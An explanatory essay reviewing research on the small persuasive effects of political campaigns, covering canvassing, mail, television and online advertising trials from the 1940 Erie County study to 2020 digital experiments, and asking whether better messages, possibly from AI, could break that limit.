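# Do the small effects of political campaigns show a ceiling on mass persuasion?

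## What does it mean to say that campaigns have minimal effects?

Political campaigns spend much of their money and volunteer time contacting voters through door-knocking, leaflets, phone calls, texts and advertisements. Political scientists use the term "minimal effects" for the claim that these messages change few people's votes. The claim is about how people choose between candidates. It does not cover whether they vote at all, which campaigns influence more easily, or what candidates do besides sending messages. A party may well gain votes by dropping an unpopular policy, for example, and the evidence for minimal effects has no bearing on that.

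### How the claim rose, fell and returned

The claim goes back to a study of the 1940 American presidential election between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed the campaign in Erie County, Ohio, and published the results in 1944 as *The People's Choice*. According to *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983), interviewers called at every fourth house in the county in May. From about 3,000 people, the researchers drew four matched groups of 600. They interviewed one group every month until just after the vote. They interviewed each of the other groups only once more, to check whether repeated questioning was itself changing people's minds, and found that it made little difference.

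About half the voters had decided by May, before either party had nominated anyone, and campaign material gave them reasons to keep their choice. For roughly another 14%, the campaign "activated" a preference that their religion, income and place of residence already predicted. Among voters whose traits most favored the Republicans, 74% voted Republican, compared with 17% of those whose traits most favored the Democrats. Only about 8% of voters switched sides.

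Part of the reason was that the messages did not reach the people most open to them. Even in the last twelve days, only 54% of respondents had listened to a political talk on the radio, and the heaviest consumers of campaign news were largely people who had already decided. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) point out in *Persuasion*, an economics working paper, that switching was, if anything, rarer among those with more exposure. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues thought that conversation was more persuasive than broadcasting, though in 1944 this was still closer to a conjecture than a finding. Pooley (2023), in *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge*, traces the idea to Lazarsfeld's research on educational radio in the late 1930s.

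Joseph Klapper, who had worked at Lazarsfeld's research bureau at Columbia University, turned such results into a general account. Klapper (1957), in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, reported that people in Erie County kept their opinion about ten times as often as they converted, and that a study of the 1948 election in Elmira found a ratio of nine to one. He argued that people choose what to read and hear, interpret it to fit what they think, and forget much of the rest. They also belong to groups that share their opinions and discourage them from changing their minds. Klapper allowed that media could change minds where these influences were absent or happened to favour change. His 1960 book established reinforcement, rather than conversion, as the standard account of mass communication's effect.

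This evidence had a weakness that better interviewing could not fix. Counting the people who change their minds doesn't show what voters would have done without the campaign, because a loyal voter whom the campaign kept from drifting away looks exactly like one who would never have drifted.

From the 1970s on, scholars mostly raised other objections. Maxwell McCombs, in his foreword to the book by Lowery and De Fleur, argued that several of the Erie County generalisations belonged to a time before television, when the vast majority of voters identified strongly with a party. Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes*, in a column on Klapper's book, recalls the idea that if party loyalty was becoming more volatile, perhaps a month of media coverage could now swing opinion. Others argued that campaigns on both sides were powerful but cancelled each other out. Newer studies also found stronger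 correlations between exposure to campaigns and voting. By 2000, the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Adam Simon could report it as conventional academic wisdom that the consequences of campaigns were "far from minimal".

But correlations were weak evidence, because people who see a lot of political advertising differ from people who see little, and campaigns target the voters they expect to win over. A growing number of randomised trials revived the old claim that campaigns have minimal effects. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 of these trials, and their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice was zero.

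### How researchers measure persuasion

In a randomised trial, voters are chosen for contact at random rather than by the campaign's judgement. From a list of 20,000 voters, for example, researchers might pick 10,000 at random for a visit (the treatment group) and tell canvassers not to visit the rest (the control group). The two groups then differ only by chance in age, party, political interest and everything else, including things nobody has measured. If their votes then differ by more than chance would produce, the visits caused the difference. Because ballots are secret, researchers must survey people about their choice or randomise whole districts and compare the official counts. Turnout is easier to measure because public records list who voted.

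Many people assigned to a visit will not open the door, so a canvassing trial can estimate either the average effect on everyone assigned or the effect on those reached, meaning the people who actually had the conversation. In 1998, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran a trial of canvassing to raise turnout in New Haven. Turnout was 44.8% in the control group and 47.2% in the treatment group, a gain of 2.4 percentage points across everyone assigned. Canvassers had spoken to only about 28% of the treatment group. If the visits affected only the people canvassers spoke to, the effect on those reached was 2.4 / 0.28, or about 8.6 points. Comparing the people who answered the door with the control group would be wrong, because people who answer may be more likely to vote anyway.

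The size of a campaign effect also depends on the unit used to report it. In a two-candidate race, a move from 50–50 to 51–49 is one percentage point of vote share but two points of margin, the gap between the candidates. A report that an advertisement "moved the race by two points" could therefore mean two points of vote share or two points of margin, and the first effect is twice as large as the second. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, while a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home changes it by one.

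Chance also makes each estimate uncertain. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated trials, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion evenly split, the interval extends about 4.4 points on either side of the estimate. Researchers couldn't use a trial of that size to distinguish a useless leaflet from one that would decide most close elections. Without extra information about the participants, they would need roughly 77,000 people per group to narrow the range to half a point either way. If the campaign reaches only a quarter of the people assigned to it, the interval for the effect on those reached is four times as wide. This is why Kalla and Broockman pooled many trials, and why an estimate of "zero" always means a range around zero.

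The discussion so far has been about field experiments, which randomise real campaign activity among real voters. In a survey experiment, researchers show a message to recruited participants and usually ask for their views straight away. This is cheap, and almost everyone sees the message. It also removes most of the obstacles a campaign faces, such as unopened mail, rivals' replies and the weeks between hearing an argument and voting. Kalla and Broockman consider it obvious that effects will be smaller in the field. It is harder to say how much smaller, so a three-point effect in a survey does not imply a three-point effect on election day.

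### The persuasion rate

A trial in which few people received the message will show a small effect even if the message was excellent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, the published version of their survey, put studies on a more equal footing with a measure that DellaVigna had introduced with Ethan Kaplan. The persuasion rate is the share of people exposed to a message, and not already on its side, whom it brings over:

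$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the message asks, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares that received it, and $y_0$ is the share that would have done it with no message. Researchers seldom observe $y_0$ directly and usually use $y_C$ instead.

Suppose a candidate wins 50.2% of the vote in areas with an advertising campaign and 50.0% in areas without it. If exposure to the advertisements is 40 percentage points higher in the first areas, and half the voters would have supported the candidate anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.002 / 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. Among 1,000 voters, the campaign reaches an extra 400, of whom 200 were not already supporters, and it gains two votes, or 1% of those 200.

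The same arithmetic can turn a dull result into a striking one. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one point, when only 10% of the treatment group received it and 80% would have voted regardless. That gives 0.01 / 0.1 / 0.2, a persuasion rate of 50%. Real cases show it as well. In a Virginia trial, free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* raised the reported Democratic vote by 11.2 points, while the arrival of the Fox News channel on local cable systems raised the Republican share by 0.4 points. The first effect is 28 times the second. But nearly everyone assigned a subscription got the newspaper, while Fox News added only 3.7 points of exposure, and the persuasion rates come out at about 20% and 12%. (For vote shares the economists adjust the formula, since a message can bring out a new voter as well as switch an existing one. The worked example above ignores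 this.)

So a small change in the vote may come from a weak message, low exposure, or a shortage of people left to convince. The persuasion rate helps to separate these explanations, but only partly, because it is an average over the people a particular message happened to reach, and it depends on how good the message was and what its audience already believed. The 1% rate in the example implies that advertising to everybody would yield half a point only if the people not yet reached would respond like those already reached, and there is no general reason to expect that. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* also concludes that the usual calculation of the rate generally does not recover the true causal rate, and often overstates it.

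### One more contact, with the campaign still running

When researchers randomly choose which voters get an extra visit or letter, both groups still watch the same debates, see the same television advertisements and get the same leaflets from the other side. The trial therefore measures what one more contact adds while everything else continues. It doesn't measure what would happen if the candidate stopped campaigning and the opponent carried on.

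Kalla and Broockman count this as a strength, since it rules out the argument that campaigns look weak only because they cancel each other out. A rival who doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group cannot target them alone with a response, so if the extra contact still has no effect, the rival's response is not the reason.

By the autumn of an American general election, a voter may have heard both sides' main arguments many times. A tenth leaflet can have no effect on that voter even if the first had a substantial one. Zero effect from one more contact is therefore compatible with a large effect from the whole campaign, and a campaign that stopped communicating because of the trials could do worse than it expected. Kalla and Broockman say explicitly that they are not arguing that campaigns don't matter.

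### Hard ceiling or message limit

If the trials are accurate, more campaign contact of the usual kind changes almost no votes in a general election. There are two ways to interpret this result.

Minimal effects may reflect a hard ceiling, a limit that comes from the audience and its situation. On Klapper's account, people avoid hostile messages, interpret the rest to fit their views and answer to friends who agree with them. If so, a brilliant leaflet would fail along with a bad one. Or the effects may reflect a message limit, one that comes from the messages used so far. Trials can only test messages that somebody has written and delivered, and those came from ordinary campaigns that used ordinary scripts, were short of time and mostly couldn't answer an individual voter's doubts. An average effect of zero across such messages is weak evidence about how a much better one would do. Kalla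 and Broockman leave open that campaigns could develop more persuasive messages.

If persuasion has a hard ceiling, effects should stay flat as messages improve, whoever or whatever is doing the persuading, but if the messages are the limit, effects should rise with their quality or with the number of people who get the better version. This was difficult to test for decades because nobody had a persuader clearly better than a good human campaigner, though conversational AI may now be one. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and suggest that AI persuasion operates on a different scale, but they warn that the evidence comes from controlled online experiments.

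If there is a hard ceiling on mass persuasion, a company or government with the most capable AI systems would win few extra votes by producing better arguments than its rivals. But if campaigns have small effects because of the messages they use, better AI could give it more political influence than its rivals, provided it could also get voters to listen.

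## How many votes do canvassing, mail and phone calls change?

Kalla and Broockman estimated in 2017 that a visit, call or leaflet in the last two months of an American general election changes about one vote in 800. Their pooled estimate was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. At the top of that interval, contact would change about one vote in 175.

### Pooling 40 earlier studies

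Kalla and Broockman started from a list of known studies, sent it to several academic mailing lists and asked most of the researchers whose work was on it what was missing. They accepted studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television and online advertising in American elections. Most were randomised, but some were natural experiments, in which some voters happened to get a message and similar voters did not. They left out studies of candidate choice that had no control group. They heard of at least five more trials with null results that nobody had written up.

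The studies reported their results in different units, so Kalla and Broockman converted each one into points of vote share. They halved any effect on the margin between two candidates. When a campaign had reached only some of the people it meant to contact, they divided the effect by the share reached, which can produce extreme estimates. In one Pennsylvania trial, support for the candidate was 6 points lower among voters assigned to a visit. According to their online appendix, Kalla and Broockman assumed that canvassers had reached a fifth of these voters, so they recorded an effect of −30 points, with an interval from −60 to just above zero.

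Results like this barely affect the average, because pooling gives precise studies more weight. But one very precise study can then dominate. Here it was a trial of mail in a congressional race between an incumbent and a weak challenger who did not actively campaign. Based on official ward results, the mail's estimated effect was 0.01 points, give or take half a point. Weighting the manuscript's 29 estimates by their precision reproduces the 0.13 and gives this trial about 72% of the total weight. Without it, the same calculation gives an average of about 0.4 points, or one voter in 230, and possibly as many as one in 80. The interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 1.2 points. The effect of late contact still looks small without the ward trial, but the estimate is much less precise than it first appears.

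The manuscript also has separate averages for early contact and for other kinds of election:

| Election and timing | Average effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
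| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear and significant, but the interval for the average includes zero. The seven estimates in that average vary widely. Automated calls in a state supreme court primary added 0.4 points, while a candidate for county commissioner who knocked on doors herself gained 42 points, with an interval from 5 to 80. Campaigns probably persuade more people in primaries, but this average is not a reliable estimate of how many.

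The result for ballot measures is firmer. More than half of the 23 estimates come from one trial in Oregon in 2008, in which voters received a mailed guide with recommendations on twelve measures. The official results moved between 1.6 and 2.8 points towards the recommendation on the ten contested measures, and hardly moved on the two uncontested ones. So an active opposing campaign doesn't by itself prevent persuasion. Kalla and Broockman think campaigns can persuade people in ballot measures and primaries in large part because no party label separates the choices.

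### Nine studies with Working America

Face-to-face conversation raises turnout more than other kinds of contact do, so it also seemed the most likely to change votes, but the evidence was thin. Eight earlier studies of personal contact close to a general election found an average effect on votes of −2 points, with a combined interval from about −5 to +1.

Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO, a federation of American labour unions. Working America pays canvassers to go door to door, usually for Democrats. The two researchers advised it without pay on nine studies in 2015 and 2016. Seven were randomised trials, and the other two compared voters' opinions over time.

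For each trial, pollsters sent letters inviting voters whom Working America considered persuadable to take a paid online survey. Neither the letter nor the survey mentioned Working America. The organisation then randomly assigned half of the respondents to a persuasion visit and half to a placebo visit about something else, such as where they got their news. The pollsters later resurveyed the people in both groups who had come to the door.

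The placebo solved the problem of unanswered doors by showing which people in the comparison group would answer the door to a canvasser. The researchers could then compare them directly with the people who had heard the persuasive message. They no longer had to average over everyone, including people who never answered, and then divide by the share reached, and they could learn something from quite small samples. In a 2015 trial in Washington state, canvassers spoke to 401 people, and 291 of them completed the next survey.

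In the persuasion visits, canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred. The canvassers then presented Working America as independent of the parties and explained the candidates' records on that issue. The message was more tailored than a leaflet, although the same staff wrote every script to a similar outline.

Working America had already shown that it could persuade people in other elections. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, its visits raised support for Jim Kenney by about 11 points, measured about a week later. A survey of only 155 people in the last week of the campaign still gave an estimate of 9 points, but chance could easily explain that result. Without adjusting for voters' earlier answers, the later estimate was little more than 1 point. In the 2016 general election, Working America's canvassers also raised turnout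 in North Carolina by nearly 2 points, 43% more than similar visits usually achieve.

They had much less success at changing votes that autumn. Across the randomised trials in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri, the average effect on opinion in the last two months was about −0.25 points of vote share (interval −2.2 to 1.7). Kalla and Broockman then pooled these results with Working America's two comparisons over time and the earlier studies of late personal contact. The average effect was 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66), compared with 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83) for mail, leaflets and advertising. On this evidence, personal contact could still change as many as one vote in every 60 conversations.

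Most voters hadn't already heard from too many other canvassers, so that probably doesn't explain why the canvassing failed. In an election-day survey of 5,446 people, 26% recalled a campaign contacting them in person, while more than 92% recalled television advertising. Of the 718 respondents whom Working America's canvassers had visited, only 38% recalled any in-person contact, so most of the conversations seem to have been forgettable.

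The contrast between the Philadelphia primary and the general election still suggests that the setting matters a great deal. Working America used similar methods in both, and if it were simply bad at persuasion, it should have failed in the primary too. However, the contrast shows only that one kind of conversation worked less well in a general election.

### Early contact that fades

Visits and mail sometimes do change opinions months before a general election. Researchers have rarely checked whether the change lasts, and more rarely still repeated the same contact near election day. Two of the Working America trials and an earlier trial of mail have at least part of this evidence. The effects below are in percentage points:

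| Trial | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail in state senate races, 2012 | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Canvassing in Ohio's US Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing in a Washington state house race, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

In Ohio, early visits worked better than late ones. Chance would not easily explain the difference, but the late estimate comes from a non-randomised comparison. A trial of television advertising in Texas also found an early effect, which disappeared within a week. These results support Kalla and Broockman's view that early persuasion usually fades and that the same methods stop working as the election approaches.

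The evidence of fading is weaker in some of the individual trials. The later estimate for mail has an interval from about −4.8 to 3.4, so it doesn't rule out the original 3-point effect. The later Washington estimate is also compatible with no fading. In Ohio, the only clear early success was the effect of the August visits on the Senate race. Visits in May and June moved that race by about half a point, and the August visits did little better in the presidential race. If chance inflated the August Senate result, a second survey would tend to find a smaller effect even if the true effect hadn't faded.

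In either case, a campaign that surveys people a few days after contacting them in August may pay for thousands more visits based on an effect that won't exist in November.

### Finding the few voters who respond

Kalla and Broockman found a few cases of persuasion close to a general election. In these cases the candidate was unusual or had taken an unpopular position, and the campaign had spent heavily to find the voters who might care. Kalla and Broockman warn that the results could be statistical flukes.

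Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position. Many didn't realise that the Republican incumbent did not consistently support abortion rights. The group corrected this with three pieces of mail and a phone call. Support for his opponent was 64.4% among those it contacted and 60.5% in the control group, a difference of 3.9 points. A campaign would struggle to repeat this in many places, because it needs an incumbent who disagrees with voters on an issue they care about, and most voters never answer the kind of survey that would identify them.

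Working America searched for responsive voters by running randomised trials first, then sending canvassers mainly to the groups that had moved towards its candidate for the rest of the campaign. In North Carolina, its canvassers left a flyer attacking the governor over HB 2, an unpopular state law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to react well to the flyer and white voters badly, which Working America hadn't expected, so it removed many white voters from its list. It could do this only because the state's voter rolls record race and because canvassers, unlike television advertisements, can skip a house.

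The canvassers also left literature about a nonpartisan race for the state supreme court. In the randomised trial, support for the endorsed candidate rose by about 9 points, compared with 3.7 points for the candidate for governor, an estimate whose interval included zero. The difference fits the idea that a party label makes persuasion harder, although voters may have known less about the judges. Some people may also have answered the survey with the flyer in front of them, which wouldn't happen in a polling booth.

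In Ohio, Working America's later visits appeared to increase Hillary Clinton's vote share by 2.75 percentage points, with an interval from 0.30 to 5.20. The researchers hadn't randomised these visits, so they surveyed voters five times and compared how opinions changed among people who received a visit and among everyone else. This method works only if opinions in the two groups would have changed in the same way without the visits. Only about 160 people in the Ohio study had received a visit, and Kalla and Broockman urge caution about the estimate.

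Kalla and Broockman were more upbeat in a short brief for campaigners, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*. They credited the improved targeting with an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race, but gave no uncertainty intervals for either estimate. These estimates may be higher than the article's partly because they count a voter who switches sides as two votes, as the brief does elsewhere, but the article contains no similarly clear gain in a Senate race.

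A campaign couldn't have found these voters just by looking for independents. Among people who identified with neither party, the average effect in the Working America trials was 4.3 points, but the interval ran from −5.4 to 14.0. So small groups could respond even when the average effect is near zero, but campaigns currently need costly trials to find them. Cheaper ways to find out which voters respond to which arguments could therefore increase the number of votes a campaign changes, even if most people remained as hard to persuade.

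### What the trials leave open

Kalla and Broockman caution that the trials don't measure the effect of a candidate's positions or of a campaign's overall message. They also note that evidence on television and digital advertising was scarce, and that the new evidence on canvassing came mostly from a single year.

Most of the trials tested only one extra contact, so they could also miss effects that are too small to detect individually but matter together. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a party could test for this by randomly assigning whole strategies to different districts. This would be much harder, because the party would have to choose at random where it campaigned.

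In their brief, Kalla and Broockman describe voters as difficult to influence "at least with the tactics campaigns are accustomed to using today". They think better messages might persuade more people, mainly because of the history of research on turnout. Mail and calls seemed to have little effect on whether people voted until researchers applied ideas from psychology and found versions that worked much better, which campaigns quickly copied. They also mention early successes in persuasion on social issues, including a canvassing method that reduced prejudice against transgender people. But they want field trials before anyone assumes that such methods will change votes for candidates.

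### Canvassing in France

A large trial in France did find that canvassing changed votes in a national election. In the 2012 presidential race, the Socialist candidate François Hollande challenged the incumbent, Nicolas Sarkozy. According to Quartz's *Can you change someone's politics by talking to them for five minutes?*, about 80,000 left-wing activists knocked on five million doors for Hollande, starting 11 weeks before the first round. The economist Vincent Pons, who directed the field campaign, built the trial into it.

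The campaign studied in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (Pons, 2018) was large enough to randomise by precinct, the smallest area for which France records election results. Pons could therefore compare official vote shares instead of relying on what people told a pollster. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, lists the sample as 4,674 precincts with 5.02 million voters.

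Pons found that the visits had no effect on turnout but raised Hollande's share of the vote in the first round. He estimated that they also accounted for a quarter of Hollande's winning margin in the second. The effect largely persisted in later elections, unlike the early gains in the American trials. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Pons said that since turnout hadn't changed, the visits had probably won over undecided people who were going to vote anyway. The conversations generally lasted three to five minutes.

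Hollande won by about 1.14 million votes, so a quarter of his margin is about 285,000. That is one vote of margin for every 18 doors, or one person switching sides for every 35 doors if all the gains came directly from Sarkozy. Many doors would have stayed shut, so the effect per conversation was presumably larger. This rough estimate is well above the one voter in 60 at the top of Kalla and Broockman's interval for personal contact. Nationally, however, the gain is only about 0.4 points of vote share. A campaign that persuades a small share of the people it visits can still matter in a close election if it visits enough of them.

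The difference from the American results could have several causes. Utah Policy's *Does door-to-door campaigning work?* reports Pons's observation that most voters in the study had never been visited by a canvasser, so a visit may have impressed them more than it would an American in a swing state. Pons also points to France's multi-party system. In the first round, voters on the left could choose among several candidates, a little like voters in an American primary. That explanation works less well for the second round, when only Hollande and Sarkozy remained. Another possible cause is that Hollande's canvassers were party activists, while Working America paid its staff and told voters that it belonged to no party or campaign.

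The French trial covered only one candidate's campaign, so it can't show which explanation matters more. If novelty was the main reason, the effect should shrink as French voters get used to canvassers, and it might return in places where campaigns rarely visit. If the number of parties mattered more, canvassing should keep working in France and have less effect in any country where two parties dominate.

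Trials in Britain and Italy suggest that personal visits don't always produce large effects in Europe. Kalla and Broockman mention that candidates in these trials knocked on doors themselves, but the effects were smaller than in an American trial in which a county candidate gained almost 21 points. The American estimate was also imprecise, with an interval from 0.3 to 41 points. A candidate can visit only so many homes, so even a large effect per visit wouldn't change many votes in a national election. Hollande's campaign overcame that limit with tens of thousands of activists, and the official results showed that short conversations with strangers could win votes even during a presidential campaign.

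## How many votes do television and online advertisements change?

In the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012, a candidate gained about a quarter of a percentage point of the vote when the average adult saw 22 more of that candidate's television advertisements than of the opponent's. That estimate comes from official results in neighbouring counties. Estimates from other methods range from roughly zero to nearly five points, mainly because researchers measured different things at different times.

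The answer matters because political advertising is expensive. Spending on political television in the 2015–16 election cycle came to over $2.75 billion, for more than 4.25 million airings, according to *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022). Television takes about 45% of a typical congressional campaign's budget.

### A large effect in Texas that faded within a week

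Television advertising is difficult to randomise across individuals because everyone in a media market, a group of counties served by the same local stations, gets the same broadcasts. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, randomised whole markets instead, using about $2 million of television and radio advertising for Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, they chose at random when the advertisements would start in 18 markets in January 2006, and how much television airtime each market would get. In the main advertisement, Perry talked about his pride in the state over shots of landscapes, schools and doctors' offices. Pollsters surveyed random samples of voters every day without mentioning the advertising.

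In the weeks when the television advertisements aired, Perry's standing relative to his rivals rose by an average of 4.73 points. The heaviest schedule raised it by about 6 points. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, close to zero. The radio advertisements had no significant effect. J-PAL calculates that running the heaviest schedule statewide would have cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter won over. On these results, though, Perry would have had to keep advertising until election day to hold those voters.

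The trial measured what people told pollsters in the early weeks of the campaign, so it can't show how many votes the same advertisements would have won in November. With only 18 markets, a few unusual ones could also have affected the result. Perry's advertisement contained little that voters could learn from, which may be one reason its effect disappeared so quickly. Effects may last longer in other campaigns. *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election* describes a very large field experiment in the 2014 race for governor of Texas, which combined several kinds of outreach and found some durable effects on attitudes towards the sponsoring candidate.

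### Testing one advertisement at a time

Randomising advertisements is much easier in a survey. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, did this in 29 separate weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, with 34,000 people in total. Participants watched one or two current campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement, and then answered a short survey.

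Across 59 experiments with 49 advertisements, the average advertisement moved people's rating of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points in the intended direction. The interval for that estimate runs from about −0.7 to 2.1, so the effect could have been zero.

Coppock and colleagues found little sign that small averages like these hide large effects on particular audiences, though many researchers had suspected they did. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, advertisements from outside groups worked about as well as those from candidates, and independents were no easier to persuade than partisans. Democrats did respond more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no matching pattern.

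The experiments also suggest how people could have come to believe in large hidden effects. If journals had published only the statistically significant effects on candidates' ratings, readers would have seen four of the 59 results. Three were negative, so those advertisements appeared to backfire. The fourth was a gain, which *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* puts at 0.43 points on the five-point scale, almost nine times the average. Someone could easily have devised a theory to explain why those four advertisements were special.

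The case for uniform effects is weaker for votes than for ratings. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects on voting intentions had a standard deviation of 2 points. If this is right, most advertisements had effects between −3 and +5 points, a range wide enough to matter to any campaign. But the estimate is imprecise, and chance could also explain the differences.

We also can't infer the effect of a whole campaign from the effect of one extra viewing. If each additional advertisement had the same effect, the total could be large. Coppock and colleagues think this is possible because they found no significant difference in effects between battleground states, where people see many more political advertisements, and the rest of the country. But the estimated effect on votes was 1.7 points lower in battleground states, with an interval for the difference from about −3.7 to 0.3.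 Since the average effect was only 0.7 points, these data are consistent with advertisements working much less well on people who have already seen a lot of them.

### Neighbouring counties with different advertisements

To measure how advertising affects official election results, researchers need places where similar people see different amounts of it. In *Political Advertising and Election Results*, Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) found such places at the borders between media markets. Federal rules require cable companies to carry the local stations of each county's media market, and campaigns buy nearly all their television advertising for whole markets.

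In Illinois, for example, Fayette County belongs to the St. Louis market, and neighbouring Shelby County belongs to the Champaign-Springfield-Decatur market. Both counties are rural, with about 22,000 residents each and similar incomes. In the last 60 days before the 2008 election, stations in the St. Louis market, which also serves voters in Missouri, then a very competitive state, aired thousands of presidential advertisements. Stations in the other market aired fewer than twenty.

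Spenkuch and Toniatti used almost 6,000 comparisons of this kind from three presidential elections. They tested whether a county's vote shifted relative to its neighbour's when its advertising did, and used audience data to estimate how many advertisements the average adult saw. When people saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin grew by about half a percentage point, or a quarter of a point of vote share.

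Spenkuch and Toniatti's turnout results show why it matters to compare neighbouring counties. In the raw data, turnout was 2.2 percentage points higher where total advertising was one standard deviation higher. Among neighbouring counties, that relationship almost vanished. Campaigns had evidently been advertising in places where people were more likely to vote anyway.

The border method may underestimate the effect of advertising, because some households watch stations from the neighbouring market. If a share $q$ of households on each side do so, the real difference in exposure is only $1 - 2q$ times the measured one. The true effect $\phi^*$ is therefore larger than the estimate $\hat{\phi}$:

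$$\phi^* = \frac{\hat{\phi}}{1 - 2q}$$

If 5% of households watch the wrong stations, the true effect is about 1.1 times the estimate. In an extreme case where 20% do, it is 1.67 times the estimate, but 22 extra advertisements would still gain only about 0.4 points of vote share. The estimate also applies most directly to border counties, which have fewer people and lower incomes than the rest of the country.

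### Larger effects in less prominent races

Sides and colleagues applied a similar method to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. They counted how many more times one party's advertisements aired than the other's in the last two months of each campaign. In the 2012 presidential race, 100 airings amounted to roughly three or four viewings per person.

In presidential elections, an advantage of 100 airings added about 0.02 percentage points to a candidate's vote share. It added 0.04 points in races for the US Senate, 0.06 for governor and 0.08 for the House of Representatives. It added 0.19 points for state attorney general and 0.35 for state treasurer, which is 19 times the presidential effect when calculated from unrounded figures.

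Campaigns for lower offices air fewer advertisements, so the effect on actual results differs less between offices than these figures suggest. If the advertising advantage in a presidential race moved from an extreme lead for one party to an extreme lead for the other (three standard deviations either side of the average), vote share would change by about half a point. The same shift would change vote share by about 1 point in a Senate race and 1.6 points in a race for attorney general.

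Sides and colleagues think advertising does more in these races because voters know less about the candidates. In one set of national surveys, only 1% of respondents couldn't rate the presidential candidates, compared with 20% for Senate candidates and 31% for House candidates. These contests were all between Democrats and Republicans, so party labels can't be the whole reason presidential advertising changes so few votes.

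### Changed minds or changed turnout

A candidate can gain vote share by persuading people or by changing who turns up to vote. Spenkuch and Toniatti think changes in who voted explain much of the effect they found, even though advertising hardly changed the total number of voters. Using registration records for people living near market borders, they estimated that when people saw ten more advertisements for the Democrat than for the Republican, turnout among registered Democrats rose by about 0.8 points relative to that among registered Republicans. Their estimates ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 points.

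Sides and colleagues disagree. When they compared counties across market borders, the party that advertised more got no advantage in turnout. They also point out that a Democrat who votes because of a presidential advertisement will usually vote for the other Democrats on the ballot too. Advertising for one office should therefore help the party's candidates for other offices, but it didn't in the border counties.

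The absence of spillover and the larger effects in races for lower offices are good evidence that advertisements persuade people, at least outside presidential races. Whether they do so in presidential races is less clear, since almost everyone already has an opinion of the candidates. If Spenkuch and Toniatti are right about presidential races, television advertisements change even fewer minds there than the quarter-point effect suggests.

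### Two million voters online

Online advertisers can exclude individual people from a campaign, so researchers don't have to randomise whole regions. In the eight months before the 2020 election, a left-leaning organisation called Acronym spent $8.9 million on Facebook, Instagram and the advertising network Outbrain, trying to turn voters in five battleground states against Donald Trump and towards Joe Biden. It withheld all its advertisements from a randomly chosen control group. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues compared the turnout of about 1.7 million people in the treatment group with that of 288,000 in the control group (*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, 2023).

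A pollster had complained that earlier trials showed people too few advertisements, likening the trials to feeding someone a single potato chip and then testing their health. That objection largely doesn't apply to Acronym's trial. Its advertisements appeared an average of 754 times to each person whom the platforms could match to a voter record, about 60% of the treatment group. However, many of these appearances were brief, and people clicked on only 1% of the promoted news stories that made up much of the campaign.

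Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the treatment group, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. If the advertisements affected only the 60% whom the platforms matched, they raised turnout among those people by at most about 0.3 points.

Aggarwal and colleagues found signs of small effects in opposite directions. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model scored as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The interval for this 0.7-point gap runs from 0 to 1.4, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The researchers had also seen data on early voting, though not the final turnout, when they decided to divide people by predicted support for Trump. The gap fits Spenkuch and Toniatti's account of television advertising, in which ads bring out one side's supporters and keep some of the other side's at home.

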